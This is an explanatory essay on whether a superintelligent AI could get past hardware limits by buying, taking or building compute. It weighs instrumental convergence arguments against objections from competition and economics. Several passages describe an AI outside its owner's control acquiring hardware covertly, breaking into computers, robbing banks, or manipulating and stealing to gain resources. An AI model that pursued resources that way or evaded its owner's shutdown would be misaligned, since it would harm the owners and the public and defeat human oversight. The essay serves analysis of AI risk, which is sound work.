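# Could a superintelligent AI build its way past hardware limits? The argument and the objection from competition with humans

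## The claim, the objection and the terms they use

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, including research and strategy. Hardware is one thing that might hold it back. An AI runs on chips, which need memory and electricity, and a hardware limit is the ceiling these together put on what the AI can do. Compute is the computing power available for training or running AI, which engineers count in operations or in chips.

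Some writers think hardware limits would not last, because a sufficiently capable AI could buy, take or build more compute, as well as scientific instruments as expensive as a large particle collider. Critics reply that people already own the money, chips, energy and land this would take, and have their own uses for them. They add that assuming a superintelligence exists does not explain how an AI would get these resources.

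### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The argument goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The phrase now refers to a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and progress speeds up sharply. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which the philosopher Will MacAskill co-wrote, starts from the idea that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years.

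Good is mostly remembered for the idea of machines designing better machines, but he also wrote about equipment and money. He recalled a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. He thought this would be no great obstacle, because the machine could improve itself gradually "by acquiring new equipment", but he did not say who would supply it. He also thought it fairly probable that if people could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money, though he gave no argument for the factor of two.

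Good was less optimistic about the price. He reckoned that at ten dollars per artificial neuron, a hundred billion dollars might be enough to simulate all the neurons of a person. He compared this with an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. Good doubted that anyone would put up more than about a thousandth of that sum, or 100 million pounds, and even this "might be difficult to obtain without first building the machine". That was some 280 million dollars at the exchange rate of the day, so his price was roughly 350 times the most he expected anyone to provide. He was thinking of human builders, but an AI looking for hardware would face a similar difficulty.

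### The claim in four steps

No single author states the claim in quite the following form, which is reconstructed from the work of several writers.

1. More hardware gives an AI more capability.
2. A sufficiently capable AI would want more hardware, whatever its final goal.
3. A sufficiently capable AI could get more hardware.
4. So the hardware an AI starts with does not bound what it can come to do.

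Good's remark about doubling the cost is an early version of step 1. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, argued that if people create human-level AI, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow. Part of their case is a comparison between digital minds and brains. The skull limits the size of a brain, while the owner of an AI can add processors. Muehlhauser had already named some of these advantages in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (lukeprog, 2011), a post on the discussion site LessWrong under his forum name. He listed speed, copyability and goal coordination. Goal coordination means that many copies can pursue one aim without having to negotiate. Speed and copyability both depend on hardware, because a program runs faster on better or more numerous chips, and copies that run at the same time need machines to run on. Anyone who explains an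 AI's power by its millions of copies is therefore already assuming a large supply of compute. The writers Ramez Naam and Gwern Branwen disagree about how steeply capability rises with hardware.

Step 2 draws most on the work of the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Omohundro (2008) opened by arguing that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its makers designed it very carefully. In a talk on the paper that March, later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the general reason that a system can pursue almost any goal better with more space, time, free energy and matter. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) applies this to the robot, which needs computing power to run its algorithms and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors. Its goal therefore gives it a reason to acquire both, and because that goal mentions only chess, it doesn't rule out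 breaking into computers or robbing banks to get them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), calling it the instrumental convergence thesis. Certain intermediate aims raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He was uneasy with Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. Most people feel no urge to file a tax return, but they file one because trouble with the authorities would interfere with other things they care about. "Want" in step 2 should likewise mean only that an agent pursues something because it serves the agent's other goals.

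Acquiring resources is one of Bostrom's five examples. More compute would let a superintelligence run faster or for longer, and spare matter could go into backups and defences. He noted that even an agent whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources without end to check repeatedly that there really were 32. But he added the condition that acquiring resources must have no relevant downside for the agent.

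Bostrom's strongest conclusion, unlimited acquisition, is about a superintelligent "singleton", an agent that faces no significant intelligent rivals or opposition. For agents that lack an easy way of getting resources, he wrote, the investment may often not be worthwhile. He thought the same might hold for agents competing with others of similar powers, since everything within a late starter's reach may already be taken. A defender of the claim can fairly answer that humans are not of similar power to a superintelligence. But an AI that still needs hardware to become superintelligent is much closer to the human level, and competition would matter at this stage.

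The support for step 3 is thinner. Omohundro listed trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways to get resources that others hold. Bostrom considered a more distant possibility, self-copying spacecraft known as von Neumann probes. One successful probe could eventually bring in the resources of a large part of the observable universe for the cost of building and launching it, but that low cost applies only once the technology has matured. Neither author put prices or dates on these possibilities, or estimated what an AI with some servers would have to spend early on to get many more.

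Step 4 also does not follow automatically from the other three, because an AI that could get some more hardware might not be able to keep getting more. Let H be the hardware an AI has now, and let G(H) be the hardware it could have a year later by using the abilities that H gives it. The loop runs only if G(H) is greater than H at the start and at every later point up to the level of ability the argument is about. If G(H) falls to H before that level, growth stops and the AI has met a hardware limit.

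Commenting on lukeprog's post, the LessWrong user antigonus made a parallel point about design. Let f(x, y) be the difficulty that an intelligence of IQ x has in engineering one of IQ y. A smarter designer finds any given target easier, so for a fixed y, f(x, y) falls as x rises. An intelligence explosion needs a stronger condition, roughly that f(x, x+1) falls quickly as x rises, even though the target rises too. A machine of IQ 180 might be far better than any human at designing one of IQ 190, yet take longer to do so than humans took to build the IQ 180 machine. Similarly, a richer AI could pay for any given data centre more easily, but doubling its hardware again would also cost more.

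### Where the objection comes from

Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, gave an early version of the objection in 2008, when *IEEE Spectrum* magazine asked scientists and technologists about the "singularity". This is the supposed point at which machines that design smarter machines set off runaway growth in intelligence. Hawkins said a computer able to design computers that were faster than itself might speed up progress for a while, but the machines would eventually reach a maximum size and speed. He argued that exponential growth "requires the exponential consumption of resources", meaning matter, energy and time, which are always limited. Three years later, lukeprog included the remark in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* on LessWrong.

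Taken literally, Hawkins's sentence is too strong. Suppose that capability is roughly the efficiency of the software multiplied by the amount of hardware, C = E × H. Then C can grow exponentially for as long as E does, even if H is fixed. Omohundro emphasized such gains in efficiency: a chess robot uses resources once to get a better search algorithm and benefits from it for the rest of its existence. So Hawkins also needs to assume either that gains in efficiency run out or that finding them takes experiments that use hardware. A Stanford web page, *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010), attributes to him the milder view that technology improves steadily within the limits of time, experience and other finite resources. That version is easier to defend, though it leaves open how high the limits are.

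In reply to Hawkins, lukeprog granted that intelligence has physical limits but held that they easily allow enough of it to transform the solar system. That may well be true, but it doesn't address the nearer problem of how fast a machine in one building could acquire that matter, or who would object. Hawkins had also complained that a machine must acquire expertise through training, which takes time. According to *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a superintelligence "spread throughout the internet" could learn from billions of sub-agents at once. But a program with billions of sub-agents at work already has an enormous quantity of other people's hardware, and the dispute is over how it would get that hardware.

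XiXiDu, one of the commenters below the list, claimed that his criticisms were better than those of the technologists. The account is generally attributed to Alexander Kruel, who set out his case in *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* in 2012. Kruel broke the idea of a dangerous, fast intelligence explosion into five premises and pointed out that its probability is the probability that all five are true. His third premise is that the process is economically feasible as well as physically possible. He illustrated the difference with antimatter. Half a gram would match the explosive power of the Hiroshima bomb, but by his figures it would take two billion years to produce.

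The premise Kruel labelled P3.b is that an AI can create or acquire resources, "empowering technologies" or the support of a civilisation. Kruel observed that people already need billion-dollar fabs (factories that make computer chips) to run their mobile phones, and huge particle accelerators to gain new insights into nature. He argued that an AI would either have to rely on a whole technological civilisation or control advanced nanotechnology able to assemble what it needed. If it tried to get resources on its own, its plan would have to escape notice. Even a large sum of money would not be enough, he argued, because running companies takes real people, feedback and above all time, and no AI could create a new Intel or Apple in a few years without its creators noticing.

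Two of Kruel's supporting arguments prove less than he wanted. In the first, he multiplied the premises together, which makes the whole look improbable. But P3.b offers alternative routes, and an AI needs only one to work. Three independent routes with a one-in-five chance each would together give it nearly an even chance. (They are unlikely to be independent, since an owner who notices one attempt can block the rest.) In the second, he imagined a hundred modern scientists and strategists sent back to fight the Roman empire with machine guns. They would run out of ammunition and, despite all their knowledge, be unable to make more. This illustrates knowledge without industry well, but an AI would start in a world that already has fabs and power stations, and its first difficulty would be that other people own them.

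### Contested resources and the circle

Kruel's premise contains two independent complaints. One is that the resources an AI would need are contested, meaning that people or other AIs own them, want them or can withhold them. This differs from scarcity, since the iron in a distant asteroid is finite but nobody is currently bidding for it, whereas chips may be plentiful and still go to whoever ordered them first. Owners of a contested resource may still want to sell it, as chip makers do. An AI in a contested market would face a price, a queue and sometimes a need for permission, all of which one can measure. The complaint bears directly on step 3.

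The other complaint, the circularity objection, is that an AI would need the resources before it could gain the ability it is supposed to use to get them. The objection applies to the words "sufficiently capable" in steps 2 and 3, which presuppose that ability without explaining how the AI gets it.

One can accept either complaint and reject the other. If we simply assume that a superintelligence exists, it might outbid or outwit every human competitor, but we still wouldn't have explained how it came to exist. An AI might instead avoid the circularity by growing in small steps, each within reach of the abilities it already had, and still face a rival bidder at every step.

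### Company-run AI and AI outside its owner's control

The force of both complaints depends on who is trying to get the hardware. If a company runs the AI, the company supplies the hardware. Step 2 then hardly matters, because the owner's desire for profit or power can take the place of any desire of the AI's. The AI also does not have to hide, and from the start it has the support of the industrial civilisation that Kruel thought it would need. The owner still faces ordinary competition, bidding against other firms for chips and against everyone else for electricity. The circle is also less of a problem, because an owner can pay for hardware in advance, based on what it expects the AI to earn later. Good doubted that backers would do this on a large scale, and logic cannot settle whether they will, because that depends on investors.

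An AI outside its owner's control has to get hardware without its owner's consent. Omohundro's chess robot, which breaks into computers, is an example, and Kruel had this case in mind when he wrote that the plan must go unnoticed. The objection is strongest here because a purchase that would be routine for a company could expose the AI. The owner may also be able to switch off the machines the AI already runs on, in which case G(H) is smaller than H and the AI loses hardware instead of gaining it.

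The two cases can also occur in sequence. An owner might pay for hardware over many years, winning the competition for chips and power on the AI's behalf, and only then lose control of the AI. The circularity objection would have little force against such an AI, because it would already have the abilities that the owner's money had bought. It would still have to keep the hardware it was running on and compete for any more.

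## What more hardware would buy an AI

Few people dispute step 1 of the claim, that more hardware makes an AI more capable. People disagree about how much capability a given amount of hardware adds, and about how steeply the hardware needed for each further gain rises as the AI improves. If each gain takes ten times the hardware of the last one, an AI will soon need more than anyone is likely to supply. But an AI that can keep improving through better software needs no more hardware, and competition for chips and power would hardly affect it.

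### Naam's square law and Branwen's reply

Naam argued in two blog posts, which Branwen quotes and answers in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, that the computation needed rises steeply as problems get larger. His example was computational chemistry. A dollar now buys trillions of times more computing power than it did when the field began in the 1950s, yet the calculations are still hard because the work grows much faster than the size of the problem. Even the fastest methods, which are also the least accurate, take time proportional to N² for a problem of size N.

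Naam suggested that designing a mind might be similar. Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence N takes N² units of work, and that a designer of intelligence N can do N units. If the whole team that built an AI has an intelligence of 1 and the AI has an intelligence of 2, the AI can do 2 units of work, enough to design a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.41. That mind would be about 70% as intelligent as its designer, and each later generation would also be less intelligent than the one before.

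The 70% figure depends on the choice of units. Under the same rule, a team of intelligence 1 could only have designed a mind of intelligence 1, so it could not have built the AI in Naam's example. Naam's follow-up post starts instead from the assumption that an entity of intelligence 1 can create one of intelligence 2. A designer at level 1 must then be able to do 4 units of work, and if that capacity rises in proportion to intelligence, the levels run 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36 and on towards 4. Growth still converges on a limit, as Naam concluded, but the limit is now four times the level of the human team.

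Branwen, like lukeprog in the reply to Hawkins, thought such limits unimportant if they lie well above the human level. Branwen also thought it absurd to say that an AI couldn't match itself, since it could "design" an equal by making a copy. The reply most relevant to hardware is that Naam held resources fixed, particularly in the follow-up post. With a fixed amount of computation per generation, the gains shrink. One can equally say that each doubling of intelligence takes more computation than the last, and that the AI will acquire it.

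An illustration, which comes from neither writer, shows how far this reply reaches. Let the work a designer can do be its own level multiplied by its hardware. With Naam's square law, this gives

next level = √(current level × hardware).

The table starts an AI at level 2 and compares hardware that stays at 1 with hardware that doubles every round.

| Round | Level, hardware fixed at 1 | Hardware, if it doubles | Level, hardware doubling |
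|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.19 | 4 | 1.68 |
| 3 | 1.09 | 8 | 2.59 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 16 | 4.56 |
| 5 | 1.02 | 32 | 8.54 |
| 6 | 1.01 | 64 | 16.53 |

On fixed hardware, the level sinks towards 1. If hardware doubles each round, the level dips, recovers and eventually nearly doubles each round too. For any growth factor g, if hardware grows by a factor of g each round, the level eventually does too. Extra hardware therefore overcomes the square law, but only as fast as somebody can obtain it. If doubling the hardware takes a year, doubling the level will eventually take a year too.

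Suppose instead that the AI's own ability determines how much hardware it can get. If an AI at level 2 can get exactly 2 units of hardware, its successor is also at level 2. For each successor to reach a higher level, an AI at any level must be able to get more units of hardware than its level number. This is the earlier condition that G(H) must stay above H, applied to the square law.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a "recursive reproduction number" that can describe the difference between the two cases. It compares the strength of feedback from AI to AI research with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. In the square-root illustration, making the designer 1% better makes its successor only about 0.5% better, so the equivalent number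 is one half. It stays at one half even when hardware doubles every round, because all the long-run growth in the last column comes from the hardware. Rapid progress on fast-growing hardware is therefore poor evidence that AI is driving its own improvement.

Naam had partly anticipated Branwen's complaint. He said his curves omit gains from Moore's law (the historical doubling of hardware capacity about every two years) but include any hardware the AI designs for itself. They still leave out existing hardware that the AI might buy or take. Branwen thought brute force is always an option for a powerful agent, and asked how intelligent an AI could be if it couldn't get out of a single computer. But a very intelligent AI could still lack money and credit, or find no one willing to sell to it.

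Some of Branwen's other replies don't depend on extra hardware. The difficulty Naam had in mind often applies to exact solutions, and an approximate one may do just as well. Nobody knows a fast general method for finding the shortest route through many cities, but by 2007 programs had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the best possible length. Similarly, an AI designing its successor would not need the best possible design.

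Branwen added that a small advantage can be worth a lot to a competitor. By the standard rating formula, the best chess program of 2016 would have scored about 94% against Magnus Carlsen, then the highest-rated human player in history, at his peak. Its chance of winning a five-game match would have been about 99.8%. This is a fair answer to anyone who infers small consequences from small gains, but it doesn't show that the gains are always worth their cost. In a parable about worms, the character who takes Branwen's side argues that larger-brained creatures can make up for the extra resources they use as long as the returns are positive. But for a buyer in a market, the next unit of hardware has to be worth at least its price. An AI bidding against others may therefore have good reason to stop buying hardware even when more would still make it more capable.

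### Recalcitrance

Bostrom's word for the difficulty of improving a system, per unit of effort, is recalcitrance. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014) he proposed that

dI/dt = O / R,

where I is the intelligence of the system, O is the effort that people and the system itself put into improving it ("optimization power"), and R is its recalcitrance. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, worked out what happens when R changes. Suppose O = aI + b, where aI is the system's own contribution and b is that of its developers. If R is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If R rises with intelligence too, so that R = cI + d, then dI/dt approaches the constant a/c and intelligence ends up growing in a straight line.

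Benthall then looked for reasons why R might rise, using prediction as his test case because many plans depend on it. He modelled a predictor as a machine for Bayesian inference, which gives each hypothesis a prior probability and revises it as data come in. The machine can improve its accuracy only until its calculations are exact, and its speed only up to the limit of its hardware. It cannot intelligently improve its prior, since the prior is whatever it assumed before it had any evidence. The remaining way to improve is to get better data, and Benthall found no upper bound on that.

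Benthall concluded that a system trying to predict better would above all need faster hardware and better data, and it cannot get either just by thinking. How hard they are to get depends on its environment. If hardware and data become scarcer or more expensive as the system acquires them, recalcitrance rises with intelligence and the intelligence explosion may not happen. Benthall did not think the argument was decisive, but he thought people worried about AI should pay more attention to who has access to data.

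The weak point in Benthall's argument is the distance between present systems and the limits he describes. For most realistic problems, an exact Bayesian calculation is far beyond any computer, so there may be many better approximations left to find. The economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the compute needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. They measured this by the model's error in predicting text, which is close to the task Benthall analysed. But human researchers found those algorithms while their hardware was growing rapidly, so we can't infer from the figure what they would have found on fixed hardware.

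Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, made a broader case for rising recalcitrance. He argued against the hypothesis that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to exceed human intelligence by orders of magnitude. In one of Bostrom's models, for instance, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad granted that a new kind of AI might improve quickly at first but doubted that this could continue.

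One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas become harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and Moore's law continued only because companies put far more people and money into the research. Another reason is that bottlenecks limit overall progress. If an AI can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad counted mining, factory building and electricity supply among the steps that nobody should expect to become thousands of times more efficient overnight. He also pointed to resource limits in the chip industry, such as the heat that densely packed circuits produce and the rapidly rising cost of new factories.

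Thorstad's remaining argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. He cited a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential growth in compute had brought only linear gains in performance. He added that the best circuits went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence rose in proportion to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent over that period.

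One can answer that "linear" depends on the scale. In chess, every 400 rating points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. The same ambiguity affects general measures of AI. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues take from Epoch's data implies that ten times the training compute adds about 15 points, which is almost the gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and its recent Claude Opus 4.8. If capability is measured by the exponential of the index, as the economists do for convenience, the same tenfold increase in compute multiplies capability by about three million.

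The amount of hardware needed is the same on either scale. If the relation holds, a second 15 points would take a hundred times the original compute, and a third would take a thousand times. The index has followed this pattern across many orders of magnitude, which supports step 1 of the claim, since more hardware has kept increasing capability. It also supports Thorstad's view that the hardware needed for each further gain rises steeply.

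Thorstad's argument that ideas get harder to find is weaker against an AI that does research itself. Moore's law lasted through the eighteenfold fall in research productivity because research effort grew even faster, and an AI might supply the extra effort by running more copies of itself. Thorstad replied that ideas run out because of the problem, whoever is working on it. That is true, but progress can still speed up if effort grows quickly enough to compensate. The extra copies would need more chips, unless better software let the same chips run more copies.

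### Could better software replace hardware?

An AI that improved its own software on the chips it already had might never need to buy, take or build more. Researchers call this a software-only intelligence explosion. The main obstacle is that experiments in AI research, mostly trial runs of new training methods, use a lot of compute. With a fixed supply of chips, even a million brilliant AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

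Economists would ask about the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input, such as research labour, can replace another, such as compute. A standard formula is

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here Y is research output, in effect the pace of software progress. K is the compute used for research, and L is the labour of human and AI researchers. The weight α reflects the importance of compute at the starting point, and ρ determines how well one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements, so plenty of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of the other.

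Suppose α = 0.5 and K = L = 1 at the start, so that Y = 1. If compute stays fixed while labour grows without limit, and ρ is negative, L^ρ approaches 0 and Y approaches 0.5^(1/ρ). Unlimited labour then gives at most 2 times the starting output at ρ = −1, and at most 16 times at ρ = −0.25. The gains also come slowly. At ρ = −0.25, ten times the labour yields about 2.7 times the output, and a thousand times the labour yields about 8.3 times.

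Tom Davidson discusses the same calculation in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). At ρ = −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster. Davidson presents this as the economist's version of the objection and quotes Epoch AI as a source.

Even a thirtyfold speed-up would fit a century of software progress at today's pace into little more than three years. The formula caps only the pace of research, so the AI could keep improving for as long as there were improvements to find. Hardware still matters because the cap is proportional to K, and doubling the compute doubles the fastest possible pace.

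The cap is also very sensitive to the starting point. At ρ = −0.2, a company with today's compute but a thousandth of today's research labour could increase its output about 3,000 times with unlimited labour. Compute at AI companies has been growing faster than staff, so they may already be short of researchers in this sense, which would raise the cap. But their spending suggests a lower cap. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If the rest went on compute and companies spent their money efficiently, α would be about two thirds, and the cap at ρ = −0.2 would fall from about 30 to about 8.

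### What the estimates show

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of AI companies. They modelled the growth of A, the quality of a company's algorithms, as

dA/dt = θA^φ F^λ.

F is the combined research effort from compute and labour, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the ease of finding more, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for waste when many researchers work in parallel. Once AI can replace human researchers, better algorithms let the same chips run more of them, so labour grows with A. If σ is above 1, growth becomes explosive when φ + λ exceeds 1, but if σ is below 1, φ alone must exceed 1. If φ did exceed 1, a fixed team of human researchers could produce explosive growth without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

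To estimate σ, they looked at how companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to wages. A company that can easily substitute compute for labour should shift strongly towards compute, while one that needs both in fixed proportions should hardly shift. Using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they found σ = 2.58. On this estimate, compute and labour are good substitutes, and a large AI workforce could make up for a shortage of chips.

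They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computation was getting cheaper. With this change, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they also get more experiments. An AI that had escaped to a few rented servers would then be in a bad position, because it could think up new designs but test them only on a small scale.

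The data are weak because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. As they acknowledge, this assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, which could badly distort the second estimate. Even the 2024 ratio is doubtful, since Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

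The estimate of 2.58 also changes substantially with the method and data. It fell to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, and to 1.49, with a wide margin of error, when they used only data from 2020 onwards. The estimate from the version with large experiments stayed close to zero or below it in every check, but the basic problem with the research compute figures affects all the checks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote with others, describes their findings as inconclusive.

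Much depends on whether useful experiments have to be large. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Research effort then doubles whatever the value of σ, and an explosion again requires only that φ + λ exceed 1. This no longer holds if experiments have to keep pace with the company's best model, because better algorithms improve that model too, so the company can't run any more experiments at a comparable level. It might hold again if AI researchers became steadily better than people at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. Whitfill and Wu include such predictions in their model but assume that skill at making them stays constant.

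Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the whole debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. The most direct test would be for an AI company to give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues recommend this but note that it would be expensive. They suggest that companies could instead vary the amount of AI labour, or ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

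Compute may not be the only limit on AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experiments out of its model, though it acknowledges that they could be a bottleneck, and focuses on research tasks that only people can do. Better technology lets each chip do more AI research and reduces the share of tasks that still need a person. Extra chips only add more of the same AI labour. If research needs every kind of task, adding more of that labour helps less and less until AI can do the remaining tasks.

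### Can progress speed up on fixed hardware?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to avoid the argument over σ by asking about the feedback loop as a whole. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI progress speeds up although outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, do not grow. More capable AI makes research more productive, research makes algorithms more efficient, and efficient algorithms make AI more capable. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

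(return to research) × (gain in research effort from capability) × (gain in capability from efficiency) > 1.

They put the return to research at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency both seem to have been tripling each year. They use 6.5 for the last term, assuming that more efficient algorithms help as much as extra compute would. The same figure gives 15 ECI points for a tenfold increase in compute. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point must raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15%.

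The economists roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, which comes to about 9% per point. Productivity would have had to rise about tenfold to reach the threshold, and the economists also think the engineers overestimated their gains. However, 9% is an average over the whole period, and the gain per point has probably been rising, so the latest models may be closer to the threshold than the average suggests.

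In a July 2026 note for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, two of the economists called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They thought shortages of data, compute or experiments might make an acceleration fizzle out, but they did not find overwhelming evidence for any of these and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), estimated about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. Recent progress came partly from growing compute, but in this scenario software alone would have to match that pace. These estimates are judgements about a process that nobody has yet observed. They suggest that an AI could gain a good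 deal on fixed hardware, but that an unlimited run of improvements is less likely.

The economists' condition may also overstate what software can do, because it treats efficiency and compute as interchangeable, as the formula C = E × H did in the discussion of Hawkins. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative, C = min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further has no effect unless T also grows. An AI could then discover better algorithms that its hardware was too small to use.

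There is some evidence for a milder version of this. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that progress in algorithms was worth a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. The reason may be that companies' compute was growing every year, so they had little incentive to search for methods that would suit a fixed amount of it. An AI confined to its existing hardware would have a strong incentive to search for such methods, but nobody knows whether they exist.

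A company's AI can also bring in revenue, which the company can spend on more compute. Cunningham and colleagues include this in an extended version of their model. An acceleration that would fade on fixed hardware could then continue if greater capability raises revenue enough and the revenue buys enough chips. They have not yet estimated how strong this feedback is.

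## Buying and renting computing power in competition with people

The simplest way for an AI to get more hardware is to pay for it. The AI sells its work, or its owner raises money on the promise of future sales. Either can then rent or buy chips, which let the AI do more or better work, and the income from that work pays for more chips. This takes no theft or deception, and a company-run AI can do it openly.

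Suppose an AI rents a chip for p dollars an hour and earns r dollars an hour with it. If it spends all its income on rent, its hardware grows by a factor of r/p each round, so an AI that earns twice its rent can double its hardware every round. Its hardware keeps growing only while r/p stays above 1, which is the market version of the earlier condition that G(H) must exceed H.

Keeping r above p is hard because other people can rent chips too. If they run equally good software, they will undercut the AI until its work earns little more than the rent. The AI therefore has to get more out of a chip than other customers can, and that lead may not last. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, on five benchmarks covering maths, science and games of skill. If the price of an AI's services fell that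 fast while its software did not improve, work that once earned twice the rent would barely cover it three months later.

### From a small share to the whole stock

An actor with 0.1% of the world's compute would hold all of it after ten doublings, since 2^10 = 1,024. An AI that started as a single agent would need about 25 to 27 doublings to fill the memory shipped through 2027, which Epoch AI estimates could run 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at once.

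New chips delay this end point, but perhaps not by much. Suppose the AI's hardware doubles every three months and the world's stock doubles every year. The AI then takes three years and four months to go from 0.1% of the stock to all of it, compared with two and a half years if the stock is fixed. After that, it can grow only as fast as people, or the AI itself, can make more chips.

Prices would rise well before then. Suppose the quantity that sellers supply grows as price^ε, where ε is the elasticity of supply. Doubling the quantity then multiplies the price by 2^(1/ε). At ε = 0.5, the price rises fourfold and spending eightfold. At ε = 2, the price rises by a factor of 1.4 and spending by 2.8. These illustrative figures assume that the buyer makes up the whole market. If a buyer with 0.1% of the market doubles its purchases, total demand grows by 0.1%, which raises the price by about 0.2%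 at ε = 0.5.

If supply cannot grow, the AI has to get each extra chip from another user. For example, if all the other users together spend a constant amount on renting compute, the AI must spend s/(1 − s) times that amount to hold a share s of the compute.

| Doublings | AI's share of the stock | AI's spending, as a multiple of everyone else's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 5 | 3.2% | 0.03 |
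| 7 | 12.8% | 0.15 |
| 8 | 25.6% | 0.34 |
| 9 | 51.2% | 1.05 |
| 10 | 102.4% | impossible |

The early doublings of computing power each cost about twice as much as the one before. The ninth triples the cost, and no amount of money can buy the tenth. An AI that owns its chips has an advantage over one that rents, because it pays the higher price only for the chips it adds.

An AI that is a small buyer can grow for some time without affecting prices. At this stage its income limits its growth, because it has to earn more from each chip than the chip costs. The size of the market matters later, when the AI is rich enough to affect what everyone else pays.

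### Investors and the boom of 2026

Good doubted that backers would pay for an ultraintelligent machine in advance. The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel were more confident. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), they argued that an AI of human-level ability that understood its own design would almost surely attract large investments. Companies would want the profits, and governments would do all they could to build the first fully working system before their rivals did. The AI would also be immediately useful in software and financial trading, which would bring in more money.

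They admitted that investment in this kind of research was weak in 2011, but they doubted it would stay weak forever. They expected an eventual boom comparable to the one that set off the growth of the internet in the late 1990s.

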